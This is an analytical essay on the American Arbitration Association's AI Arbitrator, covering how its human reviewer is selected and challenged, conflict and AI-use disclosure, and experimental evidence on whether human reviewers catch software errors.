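The parties can name the arbitrator themselves. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Commercial Rules* of 2022, any appointment method in the contract takes priority. Two companies that agree on one person are likely to trust her. If each side instead appoints one member of a three-person panel, each appointee has a reason to favor the side that chose her. The rules still require these appointees to be impartial, unless both sides agree otherwise in writing.

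If the contract names neither an arbitrator nor a method for choosing one, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) normally sends both sides the same ten names from its roster. Each side has 14 days to strike names and rank the rest, and the AAA invites the person with the best combined ranking. For smaller cases, the AAA's guide to expedited and fast-track procedures describes a list of five names with at most two strikes per side, so at least one name always remains. Arbitrators get work under this method by not alarming either side. That is a good incentive if both sides know an arbitrator's record, but if only one side does, she mainly has to avoid alarming that side.

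An institution can also appoint the arbitrator directly, as the AAA does when nobody on the list is acceptable and available. The arbitrator then depends less on the parties and more on the institution, which may prefer people who finish quickly and cause no trouble. Institutions have some of this influence under the list method too, because they compile the lists from their own rosters, as Platt explains in an article on the website of JAMS, a large American arbitration provider.

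Random assignment removes an arbitrator's incentive to please others, because her next case doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of her last award. However, a dispute over a construction invoice could go to someone who has never read a construction contract, unless the institution limits the draw to people with the right background.

### Rule R-7

Under rule R-7 of the American Arbitration Association's AI rules, the software selects one human arbitrator from the AAA's National Roster. The parties do not see or rank a list of candidates. The law firm Dechert reports that the arbitrator has special training in the tool and that the software checks for conflicts before the assignment. The rules do not specify how the software chooses among the arbitrators who pass that check.

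A party may object to the arbitrator for bias or lack of independence, for failing to act diligently and in good faith, or for any disqualifying reason in the applicable law. These grounds closely match those in the AAA's ordinary rules. Under those rules, the AAA decides conclusively whether to disqualify the arbitrator, but under R-7, if a party objects, the AAA "will remove" the arbitrator and the software picks someone else. The November 2025 version had the same wording.

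| | AI Arbitrator rules | Commercial Rules, default method |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes candidates | The software | The AAA |
| Names the parties see | One | Usually ten |
| Removal without giving a reason | Not available | By striking names before the appointment |
| Objection for bias | The AAA removes the arbitrator | The AAA decides whether to disqualify her |

Read literally, R-7 gives parties an almost unrestricted veto. The objecting party must cite one of the listed grounds, but nobody has to decide whether the ground is true. The rule sets no fee, no deadline and no limit on the number of objections.

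The AAA has some ways to resist abuse. It alone interprets the rules, so it could decide that an unsupported accusation of bias is not an objection on a listed ground. Parties must also behave honestly, and the AAA may stop administering a case if a party breaches the AAA's standards of conduct. But that penalty would do little to deter a contractor that objects in order to delay paying $40,000.

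Automatic removal also has advantages in small cases. A contested challenge could easily cost more than the $2,500 fee, while replacing an arbitrator who has not started reading costs very little. If the subcontractor learns that its arbitrator spent her career representing general contractors, it can have her removed without proving that this would affect her judgment.

### Shopping for a reviewer

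In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator page showed nine human arbitrators. The pool may be larger, since R-7 refers to the National Roster. If these nine were the whole pool and shared the work equally, a company with 45 cases would meet each of them five times on average, while the electrical subcontractor would meet one of them once.

After 45 awards, the company might know that three of the nine enforce change-order clauses strictly. The subcontractor could not easily find this out, because the AAA keeps the awards confidential.

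If the software picks at random and never reappoints someone it has replaced, the company has a one in three chance of getting a strict arbitrator in its next case. One objection raises the chance to 58 percent, and two raise it to 76 percent. Six would guarantee a strict arbitrator, provided the subcontractor never objects. The AAA would surely notice six objections in one case, but it might not notice a company that objected once in most of its cases.

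The company can object to any arbitrator who has previously awarded money for unsigned extras, but it cannot choose the replacement or base its objection on the draft, which the parties never see. If the software's drafts usually reject such claims, these are the arbitrators who have been correcting the drafts, and the veto lets the company remove them one case at a time. Arbitrators may also notice which of their colleagues stop getting work.

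A limit on objections would help. The AAA could let each side remove one decision maker without giving reasons and decide any further objections itself, as it does under its ordinary rules.

### Evidence that selection changes awards

The best evidence comes from arbitrations between American investors and their financial advisers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, runs them. It generates a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some names and ranks the rest.

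Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others in the same place and period, adjusting for the allegations, the amount claimed, the adviser's record and other features of the case. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed. In a median case, with a claim of $240,000, that is $33,600 less.

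For 536 cases, the data also included the lists that the parties received. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average awards. If both sides had been equally good at striking unfavorable names, generosity should have made no difference to selection. Investors whose lawyers specialized in this kind of arbitration ended up with arbitrators who typically awarded about 8 points more than those chosen by investors without a lawyer.

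A rule change gave the researchers another test. Before 2007, each side could strike as many names as it liked. FINRA then limited each side to four strikes on a list of ten, and the effect of the firms' advantage fell by more than half. This finding bears most directly on R-7, which sets no limit on objections.

Arbitrators may also adjust their decisions to be chosen. To estimate this effect, Egan and colleagues built a model in which arbitrators weigh their own view of a fair award against the income from future appointments. They calculated that assigning arbitrators at random would raise the average award from 53 to 61 percent of the amount claimed, or by about $60,000. About 60 percent of the gain would come from ending the firms' advantage in striking names, and the rest from arbitrators no longer leaning toward the industry. In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay lowers awards by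 6 points because it makes each appointment more valuable.

These last figures are less certain than the comparison of the lists. They depend on assumptions about arbitrators' motives, and the study cannot show what any investor deserved. The arbitrators' identities also explain less of the variation in awards than they first seem to. Adding them to the statistical model raised the explained share from 19 to 55 percent, but a placebo test that assigned arbitrators to cases at random still produced 37 percent. The researchers corrected for this kind of noise in estimating the 14-point difference.

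Letting each side strike arbitrators can work well when both sides know them. Earlier studies cited by Egan and colleagues found that selection made arbitrators nearly interchangeable in disputes between unions and employers, because each side eliminated those who favored the other. An employee bringing a single claim without a union is probably in a position closer to the investor's. Two construction firms with similar experience may be closer to the union and the employer, so R-7's veto should do less harm between them than in consumer and employment disputes.

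### The National Arbitration Forum

The National Arbitration Forum, a company that arbitrated credit card debts, is a more extreme case. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen examined its California records and found about 19,000 cases in which the Forum had appointed an arbitrator. Consumers lost 94 percent of them. Twenty-eight arbitrators handled 90 percent of the cases, roughly 600 each, and the busiest decided as many as 68 in a day.

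The loss rate is weaker evidence than it seems, since many of the borrowers presumably owed the money and would have lost in court too. The concentration of work is stronger evidence, because an arbitrator with hundreds of cases from one source has a lot to lose by upsetting it. She also could not have read much of each file at a rate of one case every seven minutes.

Bartholet (2008), a Harvard law professor, drew on her experience as an arbitrator for the National Arbitration Forum and other providers in *Testimony of Elizabeth Bartholet*. She warned senators that one side could "purchase the justice that they want" (Harvard Law School, *Bartholet testifies before Congress about arbitration laws*). The Forum's administrator responded to her claims in a letter to National Public Radio, which VanBuren (2009) shared in *National Arbitration Forum's Response to NPR Arbitration Story*.

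Minnesota's attorney general sued the National Arbitration Forum in 2009, alleging that it was "in essence an arm of the collection industry", as the Star Tribune reported. The Forum settled and stopped arbitrating credit card debts, so no court ruled on the allegation.

The AI Arbitrator differs from the Forum in that both sides must agree to use it, and nothing suggests that the AAA steers cases toward arbitrators who favor frequent customers. The Forum's record still shows why the number of arbitrators matters. If the AAA used 90 arbitrators instead of nine, the company with 45 cases would meet any one of them only about once in every 90 cases, and would learn much less about each. But each arbitrator would also see fewer drafts and might take longer to learn how the software tends to fail.

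### Whether software should pick its own checker

It seems wrong for the software to choose the person who checks its work. An auditor chosen by the company she audits has a similar problem, because she may expect to lose the client if she finds too much wrong.

The comparison is imperfect, because the software has no career to protect and, as far as anyone knows, no preference for a lenient reviewer. The AAA can also answer that it controls the roster and sets the selection criteria, so the software only chooses among people the AAA has already approved. In September 2026, for example, it added arbitrators to its commercial, construction, consumer, employment and labor panels (American Arbitration Association, *AAA Welcomes 103 New Panelists*, 2026). Rule R-3 lets the AAA review or direct the software as needed, which presumably covers a bad appointment.

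This reply shows that people at the AAA are ultimately responsible for the choice. But the AAA also sells the software, and it benefits when cases finish quickly and arbitrators rarely rewrite the drafts. If it set the software to favor arbitrators who meet their deadlines, the software might gradually give more work to those who sign drafts with few changes, even if nobody intended this. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the parties cannot rule it out without knowing the selection criteria.

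The ordinary method also gives the institution influence. A case manager usually sends out the list of candidates, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA Arbitrator Listing, Appointment and Review*, and the parties don't know why those names are on it. But they can at least compare and rank the candidates. R-7 replaces that comparison with a right to object.

*Who Picks the Arbitrator* (De Palo and Lespérance, 2026) describes a mock hearing on using algorithms to select arbitrators, staged by JAMS and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Robert Mahari of Stanford argued that algorithms could bring some discipline to a process that has long depended on informal networks, as long as outsiders can test whether they do. Otherwise an algorithm trained on past appointments may repeat them. Enrique Molina, a lawyer at White & Case, replied that institutions could deal with those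 networks by expanding their rosters, rotating appointments and publishing statistics, without giving an algorithm any authority. He also asked who would answer for an algorithm's choice if a party challenged it.

The mock tribunal concluded that a named person should make the final appointment, be able to add candidates the algorithm left out, and record why they followed or rejected its ranking. Rule R-7 requires none of this. The AAA could meet most of these conditions by having a case manager approve each selection and record the reason, but a manager with a long queue might approve whatever name the algorithm proposed. Automation bias could then affect the appointment as well as the award.

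### Random assignment or an outside body

Choosing the reviewer at random from qualified arbitrators would answer most of the objection to letting software choose its own reviewer, because a random draw could not favor lenient ones. A random draw is also easy to verify, as when Ernst & Young audited FINRA's system and confirmed that every arbitrator in a pool had the same chance of appearing on a list. No comparable test exists for a selection based on undisclosed criteria.

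Under random assignment, a party may draw an unusually harsh or generous arbitrator and has no way to avoid her. Egan and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of awards is about 24 percent lower under FINRA's current method than it would be under random assignment. But investors also receive lower awards on average under the current method. Two equally experienced construction firms might reasonably prefer to keep the right to strike arbitrators because, in the model, strikes between informed parties make awards more predictable without favoring either side.

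A random draw also leaves the institution in charge of who is in the pool. If the AAA trained only arbitrators who liked the software, even a fair draw would always select a reviewer who liked it. An outside body, such as a court or bar association, could prevent this by choosing the arbitrators itself or deciding who qualifies for the pool. A regulator could also certify the institution, as EU countries do for some dispute bodies.

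Having an outside body choose the arbitrator for every $40,000 dispute would add cost and delay to a process that parties use to avoid both. The outside body would also need to be independent itself. The National Arbitration Forum was formally separate from the credit card companies, but that gave borrowers little protection if, as Minnesota alleged, the Forum depended on the debt collection industry. It would cost less for the outside body to approve the pool of arbitrators once a year and audit how they are drawn from it, while the AAA still handles each appointment.

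## What the human decision maker and the institution must disclose

A fair draw can still select an arbitrator who once worked for the contractor, and the subcontractor will not know unless someone tells it. Arbitration has long relied on arbitrators to disclose such ties. When software is involved, the parties also have reason to ask whether the arbitrator is using AI tools they don't know about, and whether the institution that appointed her has a stake in the tool whose work she is checking. Conflict rules cover personal ties in detail, but guidance on the use of AI is newer and mostly optional, and arbitration rules barely address the institution's stake.

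### Personal conflicts

Under rule R-7(a)(ii) of the American Arbitration Association's AI rules, the human arbitrator must disclose "anything that might reasonably raise doubts" about her impartiality or independence. The rule's examples are bias, a financial or personal interest in the outcome, and past or present relationships with a party or its representatives. The duty lasts throughout the case, so if she realizes halfway through a wiring dispute that the inspector who approved the work is her brother-in-law, she must disclose it then.

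Under the International Bar Association's *Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration*, revised in 2024, an arbitrator should disclose facts that may raise doubts in the parties' eyes, even if she thinks the doubts are unfounded. She has to step down only if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would have justifiable doubts, so she can disclose something minor without conceding that she is unfit to serve. Under Rule R-7, however, any objection removes her, which gives an arbitrator who wants the work a reason to decide that a borderline fact is not worth mentioning.

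The guidelines also sort common situations into colored lists. A significant financial interest in a party is on the red list, and an arbitrator who has one should not serve. Two appointments by the same party within three years are on the orange list, so she should disclose them. A legal opinion she published without reference to the case is on the green list, and she need not disclose it.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a large arbitral institution, tightened its disclosure standard in 2026. Under its new rules, an arbitrator who is unsure whether to disclose something should disclose it. The bar association's guidelines and the ethics code for American commercial arbitrators already included the same standard. The AAA's AI rules contain no such sentence.

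### A conflict checklist written by software

An arbitrator can disclose her ties to the people involved in a case only if she knows who they are, so someone has to give her their names. On the AAA's platform, the software proposes a conflict checklist and the parties review it, according to Gorer. This step does not appear in the rules.

In the invoice case, the software could collect the names of both companies, their lawyers, the site manager and the inspector from the uploaded documents. It might also pick up an engineer copied on one email, whom both sides had forgotten. But it cannot find names that aren't in the file, such as those of the contractor's parent company or an insurer that will pay the award. The parties probably know these names but may not add them, because people reviewing a finished list tend to check its entries instead of asking what is missing. An arbitrator reviewing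 a draft award can make the same omission error.

The ICC's 2026 rules require each party, when it files its first document, to list the people and entities it thinks the arbitrators should consider, with reasons, and to separately identify any outside funder with an economic interest in the result, as SANDS's *ICC Rule Changes* explains. The AAA could combine the two methods by asking each side for names before showing it the software's list. This would add a few minutes to the filing but make the parties search their memories.

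### The arbitrator's own use of AI

Parties who choose the AI Arbitrator know that software will write the draft, but not whether the human arbitrator will then paste that draft into a separate chatbot to check it. If she does, she is using a second program that the parties did not agree to, and its terms of use may put their documents at risk.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AAAi Standards*, arbitrators should tell the participants "the ways in which AI informs the neutral's process", a neutral being an arbitrator or mediator. The standards don't limit disclosure to important uses of AI, but they also set no deadline or level of detail. The AAA published them in May 2025 to replace principles from 2023, according to *The AAAi Standards for Use of AI in ADR*. The AAA only "encourages" arbitrators to apply the standards, so a party would have difficulty enforcing them.

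The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, a nonprofit that promotes arbitration of technology disputes, imposes no general duty to disclose AI use. It published the first arbitration guidelines specific to AI in April 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* (2026). Allgeyer (2024) recounts that the center had considered two stricter versions. The first required disclosure if someone relied on AI output instead of the original source, in an unexpected way that could materially affect the proceedings. The second required disclosure whenever AI helped prepare an important document or could affect the outcome. After public comments, the center adopted neither. Participants now decide case by case whether to disclose, considering due process and legal privilege. The second version would clearly have required the arbitrator to disclose her question to the chatbot. The first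 probably would not have, if she had also read the exhibits.

The center did keep one firm duty, which is that an arbitrator must tell the parties before she relies on AI-generated information from outside the record. California's new statute will make a similar rule binding in January 2027.

The strictest approach comes from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London. Under its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)*, arbitrators should consult the parties before using an AI tool and refrain from using it if either party objects, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Ciarb's template agreement requires the arbitrator to disclose any AI use in advance. Its longer model order applies to "high risk" uses, including those that could let software influence the award. The arbitrator must give written notice and allow 14 days for comments,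 and either party may ask for a hearing. She has 14 days after the hearing to issue a written decision, and if she misses that deadline she may not use the tool.

That procedure is too long for a dispute over a $40,000 invoice. Parties in AAA cases avoid most of it by agreeing to the software at the start, but that agreement would not cover a second program. A shorter procedure would suit small cases better. The arbitrator would name any other tool when she accepts the appointment, and either side could refuse its use.

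The guideline provides that disclosure "may be required" if AI may affect the evidence or the outcome, and it appears in a part that deals with the parties' use of AI. Commentators sometimes overstate it. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration*, for example, describes it as requiring disclosure in those circumstances.

The main rule revisions of 2026 did not create a general duty to disclose AI use either. South Korea's new international rules encourage an early discussion of AI, A&O Shearman reports. The Vienna arbitration center leaves disclosure to the arbitrator, according to Lewis Silkin, and the London Court of International Arbitration had no AI code as of February, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*. The ICC's revised rules do not mention AI. Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence*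 argues that they still govern its use, because arbitrators must make every effort to produce an enforceable award, and secret, unchecked use of AI could get an award annulled. On that reading, a careful arbitrator has good reason to disclose AI use, but a party who asks about it still has no right to an answer.

Practitioners disagree about whether to go further. At a Singapore panel in August, reported in *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026), Alexander Fenner of Boeing saw little benefit in arbitrators using AI without informing the parties. Michele Sonen of Jus Mundi agreed that arbitrators should disclose their use of AI, but was wary of a mandatory institutional rule and preferred model clauses. Oliver Armas of the law firm Hogan Lovells said his tribunals already set out in their procedural orders what participants must disclose.

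If disclosure is optional, arbitrators may keep quiet about using AI to protect their reputations. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than people who kept quiet. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use, but exposure is unlikely if an arbitrator checks her citations, which the arbitrator in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* failed to do.

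### A reviewer who helped build the tool

Mike Pipkin is a construction lawyer and arbitrator with more than 35 years of experience. In 2025 he joined a group of construction lawyers who tested the AI Arbitrator's outputs, judged the logic of each step and gave the developers weekly feedback. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, an essay on the American Arbitration Association (AAA) website, he recounts how he started as a skeptic and came to trust the system. The AAA now displays 17 arbitrators on the product page, including Pipkin, up from nine in June.

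Nothing suggests that Pipkin has a financial interest in the software, and he has been open about his role. But a subcontractor that receives a notice with his name on it might never find the essay. Should the notice mention his work on the tool?

Rule R-7 does not clearly require an arbitrator to disclose having tested the software. Testing software is neither a relationship with a party nor an interest in the outcome of the invoice dispute, so only the rule's general wording about reasonable doubts could apply. The bar association's orange list includes an arbitrator who holds a decision-making position at the institution and took part in its decisions about the case, but a tester's role is much smaller.

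The case for disclosing that an arbitrator tested the software is that testers help shape it and may then miss its faults. According to the American Arbitration Association, feedback from pilot arbitrators helped refine how the software identifies claims and evaluates evidence. If a tester had approved of drafts that rejected every claim without a signed change order, he would see nothing wrong with a draft that rejected the subcontractor's claim for the same reason, much as writers overlook mistakes in their own prose. A tester who has publicly endorsed the tool may also be slower to conclude that it has failed.

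Testers also have an advantage, because they have watched the software make mistakes and know where to look. Training research cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor gives this some support, since people who had seen a system fail were less prone to automation bias. A tester could be the best reviewer on the panel. Nobody has compared testers with other arbitrators, so it seems justified to require disclosure but not to disqualify them.

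One sentence in the appointment notice would be enough to disclose that the human decision maker had tested the software, but under R-7 a party could use that sentence to have every former tester removed. If the AAA decided such objections itself, it could disclose the testing work without losing the people who know the software best.

In *Monster Energy v. City Beverages* (2019), an American appeals court considered a stronger tie between an arbitrator and an institution. It vacated an award in Monster's favor because the arbitrator had not disclosed that he co-owned JAMS, which had administered 97 arbitrations for Monster in five years. He had told the parties that he had an economic interest in JAMS's overall success. The court held that he should also have disclosed his ownership and JAMS's substantial business with Monster.

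The AAA is a nonprofit and its arbitrators own no part of it, so the holding does not apply to Pipkin. The second half of the court's concern still applies to the institution. If one contractor brought 45 cases a year to the AI Arbitrator, that contractor would be about as important to the AAA's new product as Monster was to JAMS, and a subcontractor facing it for the first time would want to know.

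### What the institution could reveal about its software

The AAA has disclosed more than many software vendors do, including the number of construction awards it used for training and its work with McKinsey. Under its own standards, institutions should "clearly communicate the choices made in developing AI applications". However, its descriptions of the product are not entirely consistent.

The product page describes the AI as acting "mainly as an analytical and summarizing tool". Diana Didia, chief information and innovation officer of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), went further in the association's March 2026 interview *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, describing a system that performs substantive legal analysis and proposes outcomes that arbitrators must validate. The product page also invites parties to validate a "case narrative and analysis", but later states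 that they do not see the analysis of key issues. In October 2025 the AAA promised that parties would always know "how the decision is made". The current page promises that they will know "what the final decision is". The change may be ordinary editing, and the newer wording is more accurate.

Four further disclosures would help to varying degrees.

The AAA cannot publish its training data because the awards are confidential. Gorer worries that such data may be incomplete, selective or curated by the institution, and outsiders have no way to check. Summary figures would partly address this concern without identifying anyone. For example, the AAA could report how many of the awards involved claims for unsigned extras and how often the claimant won them. Ciarb's guideline already allows arbitrators to consider an AI tool's training data and ask for any bias audits when one party challenges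 the other's tool as biased. It seems reasonable to expect at least as much disclosure from an institution whose tool drafts the award.

Ties to vendors matter less in most cases. McKinsey, for example, has no obvious interest in who pays for the electrician's wiring. The tie would matter if a party were also a large McKinsey client, or if the developer earned a fee for each award. The institution would have to disclose such arrangements itself, because a checklist drawn from the parties' documents would not reveal them.

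An error rate would be the most useful figure to disclose, if it came with the number of test cases and a definition of an error. Didia describes continuous performance scoring and monitoring for degradation, so the AAA presumably has something it could report. She also notes that an institution must validate a system again when the underlying model changes. A rate measured on last year's model is weak evidence about today's, so each award should identify the model version that drafted it. Didia ends by asking whether executives and boards can see how these systems shape judgment, and the parties have at least as much reason to ask this.

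An override rate would be more informative if the AAA counted changes to the sum awarded, changes to the reasons and edits to the prose separately. Separate counts also matter because publishing the rate might tempt arbitrators to make trivial edits to look attentive.

In an individual case, the signed award could state whether the arbitrator changed the amount in the draft. The subcontractor would then learn whether the arbitrator or the software had denied it the $9,000, but it could do little about the decision, and the AAA would probably see the statement as encouraging lawsuits.

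### What a party can do with the information

Information is most useful to the parties before they commit. At that point, the subcontractor can file an ordinary case instead if the published error rate is worrying, and the contractor can still refuse the AI Arbitrator at no cost.

After the appointment, the parties can still object to the arbitrator under R-7 over a personal conflict. But an objection replaces only the arbitrator. A party that learns at this stage that the software handles unsigned change orders badly would still get a draft from the same software, because the rules let a case leave the platform only if both sides agree, more than two parties are involved, or the AAA decides that the case is unsuitable.

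A party has even fewer options after the award. A court could vacate the award for evident partiality if the arbitrator hid a serious conflict, but the losing party would have to prove this without testimony from her or the AAA's staff. Under R-11, a party can pay for copies of case documents stored on the platform, except those the AAA considers privileged or confidential. The AAA decides whether the draft award falls within that exception.

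Even early information helps some parties more than others. An error rate of 4 percent is hard to judge without the rate for arbitrators working alone. A contractor with dozens of past cases can compare the figure with its own experience, but a subcontractor with one case cannot. Publishing both rates together would reduce the contractor's advantage.

### Experiments on disclosing conflicts of interest

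In the best-known experiment on whether disclosure makes the person who discloses more careful, it made people less careful. If it did make them more careful, disclosure could also work without anyone acting on it.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who got a better look at the jar. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed high.

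Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice more heavily, but not by enough, so they earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, and the advisers earned more.

The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and they may feel entitled to be less scrupulous once the listener has been warned.

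Unlike the adviser, an arbitrator has no discount to anticipate, because the parties cannot reduce an award by 20 percent on the ground that she once worked for the contractor. The second explanation could still apply, since an arbitrator who has disclosed a tie and heard no objection may feel that the parties have accepted it, and watch herself less closely. She is more like the estimator when she reads the software's draft. A notice that the tool tends to undervalue claims for extras might lead her to adjust, but the experiment suggests that she would adjust too little.

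A later study, *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or people could decide in private. This favors having the AAA, rather than the arbitrator, send the disclosure and receive any objection, without telling the arbitrator who objected.

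Church and Kuang (2009) also found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish the adviser at a cost to themselves. Rule R-7 gives the parties an easy sanction until the award arrives, and almost none afterwards. Sah (2019) found the same effect when the setting reminded advisers of a professional norm of putting clients first. Arbitrators have strong norms of this sort, so they may respond better than the advisers with the coin jars did. None of these experiments tested arbitrators, and the sums at stake were small.

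The most encouraging result comes from *Nothing to Declare* (2014), in which Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose any conflict, more of them chose to have none, and their advice improved. An arbitrator cannot undo a past job with the contractor, but an institution can choose how it pays its developer and its reviewers. If the AAA had to disclose that a vendor earned a fee on every signed award, it might well negotiate a flat fee instead.

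## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors: the experiments

An arbitrator with no conflicts and no stake in the software can still sign a draft that ignores the site manager's email. The AAA expects her to notice the omission, while critics such as Green expect her to miss it. Experiments can test this, but they need to measure both whether people decide more accurately with the software than without it and how they do when the software is wrong. Reviewers can improve on average and still accept errors they would have avoided on their own, because good advice in many cases can outweigh bad advice in a few.

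### The Los Angeles experiment

The experiment most similar to the invoice case concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant never responds. Only 6 percent of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond. Court attorneys check as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each. No opponent points out gaps in the evidence, which would also be true in the invoice case if the contractor agreed to the AI Arbitrator and then filed nothing.

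In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had designed with the court's judges and attorneys. They tested it on lawsuits by companies that buy unpaid debts, whose files averaged 55 pages. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and checked each file against seven legal requirements, such as whether the documents prove every sale of the debt. For each requirement, it extracted quotes and tables from the file and confirmed that they appeared there. It then recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the quoted pages.

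The 66 participants, all law students, received 80 minutes of training. The researchers then assigned them at random to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each, and decided whether every requirement was met. The researchers scored these answers against the majority view of three trained law students who had each checked the file independently.

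Students with the tool were right 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 6.0 percent. They also spent 25.9 percent less time on each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and deadline for suing | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
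| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The error rate, averaged over the seven requirements, was about 12 percent for students alone, 7 percent for the tool alone and 6 percent for students with the tool. Most of the improvement came from the tool. The students who reviewed its recommendations lowered the error rate by about one more percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant.

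The students with access to the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right. This over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement, and the benefit of the correct recommendations outweighed it. It appeared across the requirements, though, and Worledge and colleagues conclude that it is hard to eliminate.

The students must also have rejected a fair number of correct recommendations, because catching most of the tool's mistakes would otherwise have cut the error rate by much more than one point. An arbitrator who changes a draft may also make it worse, which is another reason not to treat a high override rate as proof of good review.

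The tool helped more with false alarms than with missed defects. When students rejected a case over the last payment date, those with the tool were right 57 percent of the time and those without it 41 percent. Results for real defects were mixed. Students with the tool found 17 of 18 mismatches between the amount requested and the complaint, while those without it found 11. But both groups found only three of six gaps in the chain of ownership, and students with the tool found one fewer faulty address. In the invoice case, changing a correct part of the draft would be a false alarm. The overlooked email is a missed defect, and the evidence on those is weaker.

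The students working alone were a demanding comparison because they had a checklist and more than twice the usual time. They rejected far more cases than the court had in the past judgments the researchers audited. The researchers think that hurried court staff might catch more defects with the tool's help than the students did. But hurried staff might not open the linked pages. The students also used the tool for only one session of a few hours, and people may start to check it less after seeing it get things right for months.

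### Earlier experiments with less encouraging results

Older studies gave less reason for confidence. In Lyell and colleagues' 2017 study of electronic prescribing, errors rose by 56.9 percent when the software wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable for the patient.

Sele and Chugunova found in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that human review could make software more popular and its results less accurate. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's scores on a math test from short personal profiles. The students could rely on an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The two estimates were nearly identical, and the researchers told the students that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

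When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66 percent chose the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did.

The results probably differ from those in Los Angeles because the Zurich students had little to check an estimate against. They could not tell from a profile whether an estimate was off by 5 percentiles or 40, whereas a Los Angeles student could open the quoted page and see whether it supported the recommendation. An arbitrator can do the same with the inspector's certificate. Her position is closer to that of the Zurich students when she decides how much to deduct for defective wiring, because the file may not contain the right figure.

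If parties react as these students did, adding a human arbitrator will make the AI Arbitrator more attractive to them, whether or not she improves its awards. But they may react differently, because the students could correct the estimate themselves and the parties would have to leave corrections to her.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better if they form a judgment before seeing the software's. In the study, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements pointing to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in one case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Participants judged the probability themselves as high, medium or low, half of them before seeing the system's rating and half afterward.

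In the case with the wrong rating, 66 percent of those who judged first were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen the rating. But those who judged first then saw the rating too and had to confirm or change it. Only 43 percent were right at that step, not significantly more than the 34 percent in the other group. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result. The AI was wrong in three of the cases, and only about 30 percent of each group were right in all three after seeing its ratings.

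Few people simply accepted the system's rating. In the first experiment, 17 percent adopted its wrong rating, while nearly half chose "medium", a compromise between the witnesses' accounts and the system's rating. An arbitrator who thought the subcontractor deserved the full $40,000 could similarly respond to a $26,000 draft by awarding $33,000. The AAA would record an override, but the draft would still have cost the subcontractor $7,000.

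### Trials with working judges

Two large trials have tested software with judges in real cases. Neither involved drafts with known errors, so they are better evidence of the software's overall effect than of whether judges catch its mistakes.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge decided whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment used age and criminal history to score the risk that the person would miss court or commit a new crime, and a second formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The researchers gave the judge the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

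Measuring the judge's mistakes is difficult because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment still lets the researchers compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, about 250 of whom would be rearrested if released without bail. If 180 people released without bail are rearrested in one group and 170 in the other, the judge must have required bail for about 10 more of the people who would be rearrested in the second group. The same reasoning works for people who would not be rearrested. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in mistakes between the groups, but not the total in either group.

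When the judge did not see the software's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in about 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation reduced this to about 25 percent but did not measurably improve the decisions. The judge also did not reliably pick the right recommendations to override. Following the software every time would still have been worse, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who did not need it, so the judge did prevent some of its errors.

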